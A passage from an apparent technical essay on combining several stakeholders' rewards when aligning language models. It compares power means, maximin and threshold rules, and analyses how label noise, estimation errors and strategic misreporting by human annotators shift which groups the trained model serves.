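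A finite exponent also breaks such ties, and if there are finitely many outcomes to compare, a low enough exponent ranks them exactly as leximin does. But at p = −20, a unit for someone at 1 counts 10^21 times less than a unit for someone at 0.1, and ordinary computer arithmetic would round the smaller contribution away. Chen and Hooker note a similar difficulty with weighted sums that imitate leximin, where the weights differ so much in size that the calculation becomes unstable.

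Leximin differs from maximin only when the worst-off person can gain nothing more. If she could still gain a thousandth of a unit, leximin would require that gain however much the others lost, as long as they stayed better off than her.

### Objections from small gains at great cost

Kenneth Arrow made this objection in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), a review of John Rawls's theory, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Arrow imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else falls into poverty. Maximin seems to require these procedures. The patients are hard to satisfy in every way, because they start low, gain little from each unit of money, and can't rise far.

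Rawls had replied that such cases will not occur in practice because societies are "close-knit", meaning that when the prospects of the better-off improve, those of the worst-off improve too. Arrow thinks this is clearly false, since a government can cut taxes on high incomes and welfare payments at the same time. He adds that if it were true, maximin and the sum of utilities would recommend the same policies, so the choice between them would not matter. Both points apply to language models. Fewer factual errors help nearly every user, so the exponent hardly matters for that kind of improvement. It matters more when one user wants terse answers and another wants thorough ones, because what helps one harms the other.

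John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) describes a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer but could live several more months with the drug. Harsanyi thinks the healthy patient should get it, but maximin favours the cancer patient, who is worse off whatever the doctor does.

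Harsanyi also had an argument for the average. As Arrow explains, Harsanyi and William Vickrey asked what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being any member of society. She would maximise her expected utility, which is the average of everyone's utilities. Rawls also has people choose without knowing their own position, but he arrives at maximin, partly because so much is at stake that people should be very cautious. Arrow objects that the utilities in Vickrey's and Harsanyi's argument already reflect aversion to risk, so adding more caution seems to count risk aversion twice.

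Is the problem confined to maximin? Pummer argues that it is not. He thinks it's better to relieve a badly off person of a serious illness than to treat the mild sore throat of someone much worse off. Maximin denies this, but he argues that anyone who gives some priority to the worse-off will have trouble affirming it in every case. His argument runs through a series of possible benefits:

1. Start with a very large benefit for the person who is currently worst off.
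2. Compare it with a slightly smaller benefit for someone much worse off than she is. If priority means anything, the second benefit is better.
3. Repeat the comparison, each time with a slightly smaller benefit and a much worse-off recipient, until the benefit is tiny and the recipient is almost unimaginably badly off.
4. If each benefit is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (so that C is better than A whenever C is better than B and B is better than A), the tiny benefit at the end is better than the huge one at the start.

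Pummer calls the recipient at the end of these comparisons a priority monster. To avoid the conclusion, a defender of priority must reject at least one comparison, though each can be made as plausible as the judgments that first made priority attractive.

How close a power mean comes to this conclusion depends on the sign of p. At p = −2, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.101 outweighs any gain for one person at 1, even an infinite one. The first person's term, 1/r², falls by almost 2, while the second person's term starts at 1 and can't fall below 0. At p = 0, only percentage changes matter, so the same rise counts the same as a 1 percent gain for anyone else. Priority monsters are still possible, because a rise of 0.001 is a huge percentage for someone who starts close enough to zero. Positive exponents limit their priority. At p = 1/2, a gain of 0.0001 is never worth more than a gain of about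 0.02 for someone at 1, even if its recipient starts at zero.

### A monster that deserves help

Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, describes a monster that lives for a very long time, cannot be killed and suffers terribly at every moment. Resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. Chappell thinks the monster should plausibly get all of any resources that nobody owns yet. He concludes that it is not absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's, and that Nozick's original monster may have seemed objectionable mainly because it was already well off.

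Chappell's monster is badly off but very easy to help, so helping it is best under both the average and maximin. In his example, the monster is at −220, nine other people are at −200, and ten units of resources are available. Each unit relieves two points of suffering if given to the monster and one point if given to anyone else. Giving the monster all ten brings everyone to −200. Chappell defends this against people who would rather give one unit to each individual, which leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. He argues that identical treatment is fair only for those with identical interests.

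Now suppose that each unit relieves the monster of only a tenth of a point. Maximin still gives it all ten units, for a total improvement of one point. Maximizing the sum would give them to the others, relieving them of ten points. Chappell's argument doesn't support maximin here, and he mentions Pummer's priority monsters as a possible difficulty for anyone who gives priority to the worse-off.

Developers can't apply power means to rewards of −220 and −200 until they add a constant. If they add 221, the rewards become 1 and 21, and at p = −2 an extra unit of reward for the monster counts 9,261 times as much as one for another person. If they add 300, it counts almost twice as much. So the choice of constant can matter far more than the choice between, say, p = −1 and p = −2.

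### Weaker priority and a different measure

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. As Pummer explains, Parfit's version of this view concerns how badly off someone is in absolute terms, not how she compares with others. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A power mean fits this view fairly well, because the weight of a unit of reward to one person relative to a unit to another depends only on those two people's rewards. Maximin doesn't fit, because the worst-off person's weight drops to zero when somebody worse off joins the group.

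A prioritarian can therefore reject maximin, as Arrow and Harsanyi do, without accepting the average. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* assumes that leximin, which gives the worse-off absolute priority, and utilitarianism, which gives them none, are both implausible extremes. One view between them gives benefits to the worse-off more weight, but only finitely more, and then sums all the weighted benefits. Developers who take this view could choose p by deciding which trades they would accept. If a unit for someone at 0.1 should count at most three times as much as a unit for someone at 1, p must be at least about 0.52.

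With a negative exponent, even a finite one, the value of one person's reward approaches an upper limit. Beyond some point, no further increase in her reward can outweigh even a small gain for someone far below her, as the calculation at p = −2 shows. Stroppa defends a prioritarian view with such a limit because it avoids implying that a single enormously happy being could be better than any population. He accepts that the view has a drawback, which he calls the Absolute Priority Principle. Pummer's argument still applies to positive exponents, and using them avoids its conclusion only by rejecting one of his comparisons. That seems acceptable in training, where developers can look at how low rewards go and check the trade-offs in that range.

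Rawls could give a different reply, since *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) compares people's prospects by their primary social goods rather than their satisfaction. Primary social goods are those that any rational person would want, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls also meant his principle for the design of social institutions, not for each decision about who gets what. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, add that he illustrates it with the average expectations of social classes and a representative member of the worst-off class.

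By this measure, someone with the same rights and income as everyone else is not badly off just because nothing pleases her. In the sharing example, if the resource is the model's behaviour, maximin gives each stakeholder half of it, whatever a1 and a2 are. This answers much of the objection about people who are hard to satisfy, but it does not support developers who apply maximin to rewards, because rewards measure satisfaction. They would have to change what they measure, which a later section considers.

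Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also distinguishes maximin as a principle of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and says his reasons for the principle don't rely on the rule. This answers the objection that it's foolish to plan one's life around the worst thing that could happen, but not Harsanyi's example of the two patients, where the doctor knows exactly what the drug will do for each of them.

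### Rules that switch between the sum and the minimum

Developers could also give the worst-off priority only up to a certain cost. Chen and Hooker discuss a rule for two people that Williams and Cookson proposed in 2000. It has a threshold Δ (delta), measured in the same units as the rewards, and scores an outcome as

r_1 + r_2 if the rewards differ by Δ or more

2 × min(r_1, r_2) + Δ if they differ by less

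The added Δ makes the two scores equal at the point where the rule switches. When rewards are close together, the rule favours the worse-off person. If raising her reward would require a large enough sacrifice, the best outcome may be one with a wide gap between rewards, where the rule adds them up.

In the sharing example with a1 = 4 and a2 = 1, only two divisions can have the highest score. Giving stakeholder 1 the whole model produces rewards of 4 and 0 and scores 4, as long as Δ is no more than 4. The maximin division produces a reward of 0.8 for each stakeholder and scores 1.6 + Δ. Stakeholder 2 gets nothing if Δ is below 2.4 and four fifths of the model if it is above. The threshold Δ has a clearer meaning than an exponent, but a tiny change in it around 2.4 moves four fifths of the model from one stakeholder to the other. With diminishing returns, divisions in between could also have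 the highest score.

Hooker and Williams extended the rule to n people in 2012:

F = (n − 1) × Δ + n × r_min + the sum of max(0, r_i − r_min − Δ) over all n people

Here r_min is the lowest reward. The formula counts everyone within Δ of the worst-off person as if they had her reward, and counts everyone else at their own reward, apart from a constant. Her weight is the number of people within Δ of her, including herself, while everyone else has a weight of 1. Suppose she is at 0.1, ten others are at 1, and Δ is 0.5. With no one else within Δ of her, her weight is 1, the same as under the average, whereas p = −2 gives her a weight of 1,000. This protects the others if she is impossible to please, but it also removes her priority if she is in great need and easy to help.

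Within the threshold, only the lowest reward affects the formula's score, as with maximin. In Chen and Hooker's three-person example, the worst-off has 0 and Δ is 3, so the other two can have anything from 0 to 3 without changing the score. Their remedy resembles leximin. They use the formula to settle the lowest reward, hold it fixed, and then maximise a similar function that gives priority to the next lowest. They continue until the next reward lies beyond the threshold, and then settle the remaining rewards together by maximising their sum.

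Neither the original formula nor this refinement always satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle. With Δ still at 3, rewards of 0, 2 and 5 score 8 on the Hooker-Williams formula. Moving one unit from the best-off person to the middle one changes the rewards to 0, 3 and 4 and lowers the score to 7. Chen and Hooker prove a weaker property for each of their functions: a small transfer never lowers the score if it takes equally from everyone above some level and gives equally to everyone below a lower level.

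## How errors in estimated rewards change who is served

Developers have only estimates of people's rewards, and an estimate can be wrong even when everyone answers honestly. (The next section covers deliberate errors.) An error's effect on the model depends on the exponent p and on whether the error distorts the scale or the level of a stakeholder's rewards.

An error of scale multiplies all of a stakeholder's estimated rewards by the same factor c, which multiplies her weight by c^p. Halving her estimated rewards therefore halves her weight at p = 1, leaves it unchanged at p = 0 and quadruples it at p = −2. An error of level adds the same amount to all of her estimated rewards. At p = 1 this doesn't affect which policy is chosen, because every policy's average shifts equally. It matters at every p below 1, because the value of giving her another unit of reward then depends on how high her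 estimated reward already is.

In the sharing example with a1 = a2 = 1, an even split is best at every exponent below 1. If developers estimate stakeholder 1's scale at half its true size, her share of the model is 0 at p = 1, 0.33 at p = 1/2, 0.50 at p = 0, 0.61 at p = −2 and 0.67 under maximin. If they instead estimate her level 0.2 too low, her share is 0.60 at every exponent below 1. So p = 0 protects the even split from errors in scale but not from errors in level.

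### Where these errors come from

Careless labels cause errors of scale because noisy choices shrink fitted rewards. Suppose annotators record a fraction ε of a group's choices backwards. If the group really prefers A to B with probability P, A wins in the data with probability ε + (1 − 2ε) × P. With ε = 0.2, a true reward difference of 1 is estimated as 0.57, and a true difference of 3 as 1.22. At p = −2, shrinking all the group's rewards to 0.57 of their true size would triple its weight.

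Estimates of ε vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5 to 20 percent as the usual range. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports 39 percent for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human choices, and nearly 50 percent for the worst datasets. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of noise, since a person with unusual preferences also disagrees with most other annotators.

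Errors of level are harder to correct, because comparisons don't fix the zero point. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) advise developers either to set the level by convention or to use fitted rewards only to compare responses. Developers who choose an exponent below 1 need actual levels, so they can use only the first option.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) requires rewards to sum to zero over all prompts and responses. This convention is harmless there because the paper has only one reward function. With several stakeholders, it would make each person's estimated reward level depend on which responses happen to be in the data. Someone with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three responses would get estimates of 1, 0 and −1. Adding a fourth response that she hates,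 with a reward of −5, would raise all three estimates by 1.5, and she would seem much better off.

### Why a minimum selects errors

Suppose ten groups are equally satisfied, and the estimate of each group's satisfaction has an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The errors mostly cancel in the average over groups. But the lowest estimate belongs to the group with the most negative error, and it is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the group's true satisfaction. With 100 groups, it is on average 2.51 standard deviations below.

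If every group's true reward is 1 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate is typically about 0.85 among ten groups and 0.75 among 100. Maximin then serves only the group with the lowest estimate, even though that group is no worse off than the rest. The error has less effect when the exponent p is finite. A unit of reward for a group estimated at 0.75 counts 2.4 times as much as a unit for a group estimated at 1 when p = −2, and 1.3 times as much when p = 0.

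Finer groups make this worse because there are more errors to select from and less data per group. If developers divide the same labels among 100 groups instead of ten, each group has a tenth of the data, so the standard deviation of its estimate grows by a factor of about 3.2. The lowest estimate then lies about five times as far below the truth.

Unequal amounts of data also affect which group maximin serves. Suppose one of ten equally satisfied groups supplied a ninth as many comparisons as each of the others, so that its error has three times their standard deviation. It will have the lowest estimate about 31 percent of the time, instead of 10 percent. It will have the highest estimate just as often, but maximin depends only on the lowest.

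If no estimate is off by more than e for any policy, the policy with the highest minimum estimate leaves the truly worst-off group at most 2e below the best it could have had. This guarantee doesn't cover the other groups.

The most damaging error is to estimate someone's welfare as 0 when it is higher, because a single 0 makes both the minimum and the product 0, whatever the other values are. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) study how to distribute aid without revealing who is poor, which requires that one person's data barely affect what others receive. They measure welfare from 0 to 1, so one person can change the sum by at most 1. They therefore maximise the sum, which is less sensitive to one person's data than the minimum or the product, and leave the egalitarian objectives to later work.

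If a stakeholder's estimated reward stayed at 0 under every policy during training, all policies would get the same score, and the objective would no longer protect anyone. At p = 1/2 the same error does little harm. If 100 people all have estimates of 1 and one estimate drops to 0, the power mean falls only from 1 to 0.98.

Jacobsen and Kohli also compare aid for selected individuals with aid for whole units, such as districts. Targeting units works better when people's welfare is hard to predict, because the errors average out within each unit. Merging stakeholders into larger groups would help maximin in the same way, but the objective would then no longer reflect a badly-off person in a contented group.

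### Maximin training with a small minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to train language models with maximin, in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that a single reward model cannot represent diverse preferences, and then fit several using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing which annotators belong together and refitting a reward model for each cluster. They then train the language model to raise the lowest expected reward among the clusters. Their experiments used GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2, both small by today's standards.

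*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the smaller experiment, in which a simulated majority prefers positive film reviews and a minority prefers concise ones. The smaller the minority's share of the data, the worse the trained model served it. The minority came close to parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20 percent.

This is compatible with the argument that selected errors should often give a thinly sampled group extra attention, because that attention doesn't help if the reward function is wrong about what the group likes. With few labels, errors affect how responses are ranked for the minority as well as the scale and level of its rewards, and optimizing a model hard for the estimated rewards builds those ranking errors into its behavior.

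Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to fit all groups together, much as Zhong and colleagues do. A shared layer, fitted to everyone's labels, extracts a few traits from each response, and each group has its own weights for those traits. The training objective is still maximin.

In one test, both groups wanted correct answers to school mathematics problems, but the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted elaborate, Socratic explanations. The table gives each model's win rate, which is how often its answer was better, by the minority's standard, than that of a model trained on the true rewards.

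| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF win rate | SharedRep-RLHF win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The abstract of *SharedRep-RLHF* reports a gain of "up to 20%" in win rate, which is the 20-percentage-point difference in the 5 percent row. With a minority of 15 or 20 percent, fitting the groups separately worked better. This may be because the minority then had enough labels of its own, and the shared layer kept the minority's reward function too close to the majority's. MaxMin-RLHF also did better with a 1 percent minority than with a 5 percent one, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern. On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF won at every minority share, but by only 0.8 to 7.5 points. In both tests the groups had a trait in common (correct answers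 or concise reviews), which is when a shared layer should help most.

Mukherjee and colleagues support the method with a bound on its estimation error. For separate fits, the bound shrinks with the square root of the group's number of labels. For shared fits, it shrinks with the square root of the total number of labels, which makes it about 4.5 times tighter for a group with 5 percent of the data. The bound for shared fits seems too optimistic, because developers can learn a group's own weights only from that group's labels. Zhong and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the smallest party's sample and keeps a separate term for each party's own coefficients.

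Another result from Mukherjee and colleagues links label noise to maximin. They state that the worst-off group is the one with the highest entropy, which measures how widely a model trained for that group alone would spread its probability over different responses. Careless labels flatten a group's fitted rewards, which raises its entropy and makes it look worse off by this criterion. But the result can't hold for all reward functions, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst-off without changing that group's entropy.

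### Annotators who contradict themselves

The discussion so far has treated each label as a true preference plus random error. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels do not reflect a preference. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that wording and the order of options affect their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues examined inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that it was skewed in particular directions. Collecting more labels of the same kind would therefore not average it out.

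Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A shift like this is an error of level. If a group's satisfaction rating dropped from 50 to 37, each additional unit of satisfaction for that group would count about 2.5 times as much at p = −2. The experiment shows how much the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't prove that the filtered ratings are closer to the truth.

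Filtering can also discard real preferences. Someone who picks A over B in three quarters of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. They would exclude answers only where the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, such as wildly different ratings of a routine greeting. Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret a term. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, both pass the checks, but their ratings measure different things, so comparing their levels under maximin makes little sense.

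Developers who use an egalitarian objective should also check which annotators the filter removes. If most of the inconsistent annotators belong to one small group, filtering leaves that group with even fewer labels.

### Models of corrupted labels

Instead of removing annotators, developers can let the reward model discount individual labels. If they know the rate ε at which labels flip, they can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it works equally well for fitting rewards. For each comparison, it combines the usual loss L (a measure of how badly the model predicts the label) with the loss L′ for the opposite label:

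((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε)

On average this cancels the effect of the flips. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

With several groups, a single value of ε isn't enough. Suppose developers assume a rate of 10 percent for every group, but one group's true rate is 20 percent. After the correction, a true reward difference of 1 is still estimated as 0.72 for that group, which would almost double its weight at p = −2.

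Bukharin and colleagues' method, R³M, doesn't need to know the rate. It gives every comparison i its own correction δ_i (delta), so that the chance of the recorded choice becomes

P(preferred over rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + δ_i)))

A penalty λ (lambda) on the size of each correction δ_i keeps most corrections at zero. When a label strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction, δ_i absorbs the mismatch. This effectively limits each label's influence on the reward function to λ, compared with up to 1 in an ordinary fit. In simulated robot control, R³M outperformed standard RLHF under random, short-sighted and irrational labelling errors. It also outperformed ordinary DPO in dialogue and summarisation with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

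Bukharin and colleagues' method assumes one true reward function and few wrong labels. Its error bound contains, up to a constant factor, the term 4s/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels and n is the total number of labels. If the corrupted share stays at a tenth, collecting more labels does not shrink this term.

A minority that supplies a tenth of a pooled dataset looks like corruption of this kind. R³M would treat the minority's labels as mistakes wherever they differ strongly from the majority's, so it could disregard the preferences of the people an egalitarian objective is meant to protect. Fitting each group separately avoids this for known groups, but the labels of dissenters within a group can still be treated as mistakes.

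### Pessimistic lower bounds

Pessimistic methods, such as the one from Zhong and colleagues, in effect subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated reward rather than trying to repair the labels. The penalty stops a model from exploiting responses that look good only because they have rarely been compared. It can also give extra weight to groups with little data.

Suppose two groups both have an estimated reward of 1, and we get a lower bound for each by subtracting a penalty of 10 divided by the square root of its number of comparisons. A group with 10,000 comparisons gets a lower bound of 0.9, and a group with 400 gets 0.5. Maximin then serves only the second group, and at p = −2 a unit of reward for the second group counts 5.8 times as much as a unit for the first. The average would weight the two groups equally.

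Whether a particular method has this effect depends on its penalty:

- For comparison with their own method, Mukherjee and colleagues define a pessimistic version of MaxMin-RLHF with a separate bound for each group. The bound widens as the group's data shrink, so under maximin a thinly sampled group does get extra weight.
- Zhong and colleagues use the same margin of error for every party, based on the smallest sample. A party gets a larger penalty only if its comparisons say less about the kinds of response that the policy produces.
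- SharedRep-RLHF subtracts the same penalty from every group's reward. This can change which policy wins, but for any given policy it doesn't change which group is lowest.

Extra weight for a thinly sampled group may be welcome, since developers often have the least data on people the model already serves badly. But the model can raise the group's lower bound without pleasing it, by sticking to responses that the group's labels leave little doubt about. The effect is stronger if developers measure rewards as gains over a base policy. The base policy's gain is exactly 0 for everyone, while any change has a negative lower bound for a group whose labels don't clearly show a benefit. Maximin then keeps the base policy, so a group with no labels can block improvements for everyone else.

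Statisticians often pull noisy estimates towards the overall average. Suppose groups' true rewards vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a small group has an estimate of 0.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.3. The best guess for its true reward is then 0.95. This adjustment makes a group less likely to be treated as the worst off because of an error in its estimate, but a small group that really is at 0.5 will look almost as well off as the rest. Collecting more labels from the group reduces both problems and seems the better remedy wherever developers can afford it.

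### Noise in worst-group training

Some methods prioritise the group with the highest loss rather than the one with the lowest reward. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one, group robust preference optimisation, which computes a DPO loss for each group and trains against the worst-case weighting of these losses. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) explains that groups with persistently high losses gain weight, and that an adjustment for group size keeps small groups from being disadvantaged.

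A group's loss can be high because the model neglects the group or because the group's labels are noisy. If annotators flip 30 percent of a group's labels at random, no model can bring the group's average loss below 0.61, even if the group's true preferences are perfectly clear. With 5 percent flipped, the floor is 0.20. The training procedure may therefore keep shifting weight to the noisier group long after the model has learned all it can from that group's labels.

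Recent experiments cover parts of this problem. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with none, 30 percent or 60 percent of the labels flipped. Every method got worse as noise increased, but the paper's own robust method, which generally did worse than the others at low noise, caught up with them. The experiment flipped labels across the whole dataset, so no group was noisier than another. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the size of the minority, but their simulated annotators always chose the response with the higher true reward. Neither experiment shows what maximin does when one group's labels are much noisier than the others', the case where the c^p rule predicts that the noisy group will gain.

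## Exaggerating, understating and reshaping reported rewards

Noise that shrinks a group's fitted rewards gives the group extra weight when the exponent is negative, and a stakeholder who understands this can produce the noise on purpose. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of work that treats machine learning as collective decision-making, warn that annotators have reason to misreport once they understand how developers combine their answers. A stakeholder can falsify the scale of her rewards by multiplying them all by the same factor. She can also falsify their shape, meaning how the outcomes compare with one another. (The next section covers reports that lower the level, including those that deny satisfaction with outcomes that are secure anyway.)

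### Why more weight never hurts its holder

A change of scale acts like a change of weight, so the question is what weight does for the person who has it. Let r be stakeholder 1's true reward under some policy, and let u(r) be r^p / p, or log r when p = 0. At every exponent up to 1, u rises with r, and maximising the power mean is the same as maximising the sum of everyone's u. Give stakeholder 1's term a weight w, and let G be the sum of the other stakeholders' terms, calculated from whatever they report. Developers then look for the policy that maximises

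w × u(r) + G

Suppose the best policy at weight w produces r and G, and the best policy at a higher weight w′ produces r′ and G′. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

w × u(r) + G ≥ w × u(r′) + G′

w′ × u(r′) + G′ ≥ w′ × u(r) + G

Adding these inequalities and cancelling G and G′ leaves

(w′ − w) × (u(r′) − u(r)) ≥ 0

Because w′ is larger than w, u(r′) is at least u(r). So r′ is at least r, which means that more weight never lowers her true reward. The upper inequality then implies that G′ can't exceed G, so increasing her weight never improves the others' combined term.

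The proof holds whatever policies are available and whether or not the other stakeholders are honest. It also holds with a training penalty if developers subtract the penalty from the sum of terms. If they subtract it from the power mean itself, the proof covers only p = 1.

A stakeholder who reports c times her true rewards gets a weight of c^p, so exaggerating helps her when p > 0, understating helps her when p < 0, and neither has any effect when p = 0. A similar comparison of two policies shows that understating never hurts her under maximin either, if developers break ties in a fixed order.

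Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, describes the same pattern for the sum, the minimum and the product.

### False rates in the sharing example

In the sharing example, stakeholder 1's true rate is 4 units of reward per unit of share, and stakeholder 2's is 1. The table shows stakeholder 1's share of the model when stakeholder 2 reports honestly and she reports her true reward, 16 times that, or a sixteenth of it.

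| Exponent p | She reports 4 (true) | She reports 64 | She reports 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| −2 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| minus infinity | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

If stakeholder 1 reports a rate of 1/4 at p = −1, her term gets 16 times the weight and her share doubles from one third to two thirds. Her true reward rises from 1.33 to 2.67, and stakeholder 2's falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Under maximin, her share rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the true rewards change from 0.8 each to 3.2 for her and 0.2 for him. Developers would notice nothing wrong, because her reported reward is 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2, the same as his.

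Her lie under maximin raises the total true reward from 1.6 to 3.4, so a utilitarian might welcome it. But the total rises only because she gets more reward from each unit of share than stakeholder 2 does. If he lies instead, reporting a sixteenth of his true rate, he gets over 98 percent of the model and the total falls to about 1.05.

How much a stakeholder has to lie also depends on the exponent. Suppose two people have the same true rate and one of them wants 70 percent of the model. At p = 0.9 she only has to exaggerate by 10 percent, which would be hard to tell from ordinary measurement error. Under maximin she has to understate instead, reporting 43 percent of her true rate, and at p = −1 she has to report only 18 percent of it. Understating therefore takes a larger lie than exaggerating does when the rule is close to a plain average, so developers with any independent evidence about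 scale are more likely to catch it.

### The race to the reporting limits

Now suppose both stakeholders can lie, developers accept any rate between 1/4 and 4, and the exponent is −1. The honest reports are 4 and 1. If stakeholder 1 reports 1/4 instead, she gets two thirds of the model. Whatever she reports, stakeholder 2 gets a larger share by reporting a lower rate, so his best reply is also 1/4. Each then gets half the model, and neither can gain by changing their report. The table gives both stakeholders' true rewards in each case.

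| | Stakeholder 2 reports 1 (true) | Stakeholder 2 reports 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 reports 4 (true) | 1.33 and 0.67 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Stakeholder 1 reports 1/4 | 2.67 and 0.33 | 2.00 and 0.50 |

Each stakeholder does better by lying, whether or not the other lies. When both lie, stakeholder 1 ends up better off than if both had been honest, and stakeholder 2, whom the low exponent should have helped, ends up worse off.

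When p is above 0, stakeholders compete by raising their reports. At p = 1/2, stakeholder 1 already reports the maximum of 4, so stakeholder 2 raises his report to match hers, and they again get half each. If n stakeholders divide the model in this way and all report the same limit, each gets a share of 1/n at every exponent below 1. At p = 1, all divisions then have the same reported total, and the tie-breaking rule decides. Once stakeholders have adjusted their reports, a developer who chose maximin to equalise rewards and one who chose p = 1/2 to reward intensity end up with the same model, the one that honest reports would have produced at p = 0.

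With a negative exponent and no lower limit on reports, stakeholders have no point at which they would stop lowering their reports, because each can always do better by halving hers again.

If the limits are instead relative to the truth, for instance because developers would notice any rate that is wrong by more than a factor of four, everyone shrinks or inflates their report by the same factor. The ratios between the reports don't change, so the division is the same as if everyone had been honest. But people who can't or won't lie as much as the others lose out.

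### How a labeller moves her scale with pairwise choices

A labeller in RLHF never states a rate, but she can change the scale of her fitted rewards by choosing more or less consistently. If response A is better for her than response B by 1, she picks A 73 percent of the time when she answers honestly. If she picks A only 52.5 percent of the time, the fitted difference is 0.1, a tenth of the true difference. At p = −2, this understatement multiplies her weight by 100. She can exaggerate the difference fourfold by picking A 98 percent of the time.

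Shrinking every difference by the same factor takes some care. If she tosses a coin for nine comparisons out of ten and answers the tenth honestly, true differences of 1 and 3 become about 0.09 and 0.18. The larger difference shrinks proportionally more, so she has changed the shape of her reported rewards as well as their scale.

Answering at random can also teach the model the opposite of what a labeller wants. If she compares the same two responses 400 times and picks the better one with probability 0.525, she has about a 15 percent chance of picking the worse one more often. She could avoid this by deciding in advance to pick the better one exactly 210 times. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) excludes this option because it defines a false report as labels sampled from a false preference, and does not let labellers flip them afterwards. A labeller who answers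 almost at random also risks losing all her influence if developers filter out inconsistent annotators, as Ghafouri and colleagues did.

Exaggerating carries less risk, since a labeller who always picks the response she prefers looks like a careful worker. Developers limit exaggeration by capping fitted rewards. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) fits a reward function to each labeller's choices and caps the length of the weight vector describing her preferences. In a power mean of such rewards, the cap would be the upper reporting limit. It would set no lower limit, because someone who chooses at random gets a fitted scale of zero.

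Pooled training, which has no exponent, also rewards exaggeration. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider labellers who each supply a fixed share of the labels on every question. They prove that a labeller always gains by exaggerating the strength of her preferences, and that no report is optimal because a stronger one would serve her better. This is compatible with Aouad and colleagues' finding that pooled training underweights consistent users, because a labeller's influence grows with her reported scale, but more slowly. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, labels show only the direction of a preference, so labellers can't exaggerate its strength.

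### Reports that change the shape

Misreporting the scale of rewards requires knowing the sign of the exponent p and has no effect at p = 0, while misreporting their shape can work at every exponent. In the three-response example, the true rewards are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Product | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
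| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

B is a good compromise and wins under all three rules. Stakeholder 1 prefers A, so she reports 1, 0 and 0, as if B were worthless to her. B's sum falls to 1, and its product and minimum fall to 0. A's scores stay the same, so A now wins under all three rules. Stakeholder 1's true reward rises from 0.7 to 1, and stakeholder 2's falls from 1 to 0.4.

She can make A win without reporting 0 for B. If she reports b, the reported rewards are b and 1 for B, and 1 and 0.4 for A. Both responses have one reward of 1, so the other reward decides, and A wins whenever b is below 0.4. That threshold is the same for every exponent p up to 1, so developers can't force her to understate more by choosing a different p in that range.

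Misreporting her scale has much less effect in this example. For A to win under the sum, she would have to exaggerate her rewards by more than a factor of 2. Under the minimum, she would have to report less than 4/7 of their true values. Under the product, B wins whatever scale she uses.

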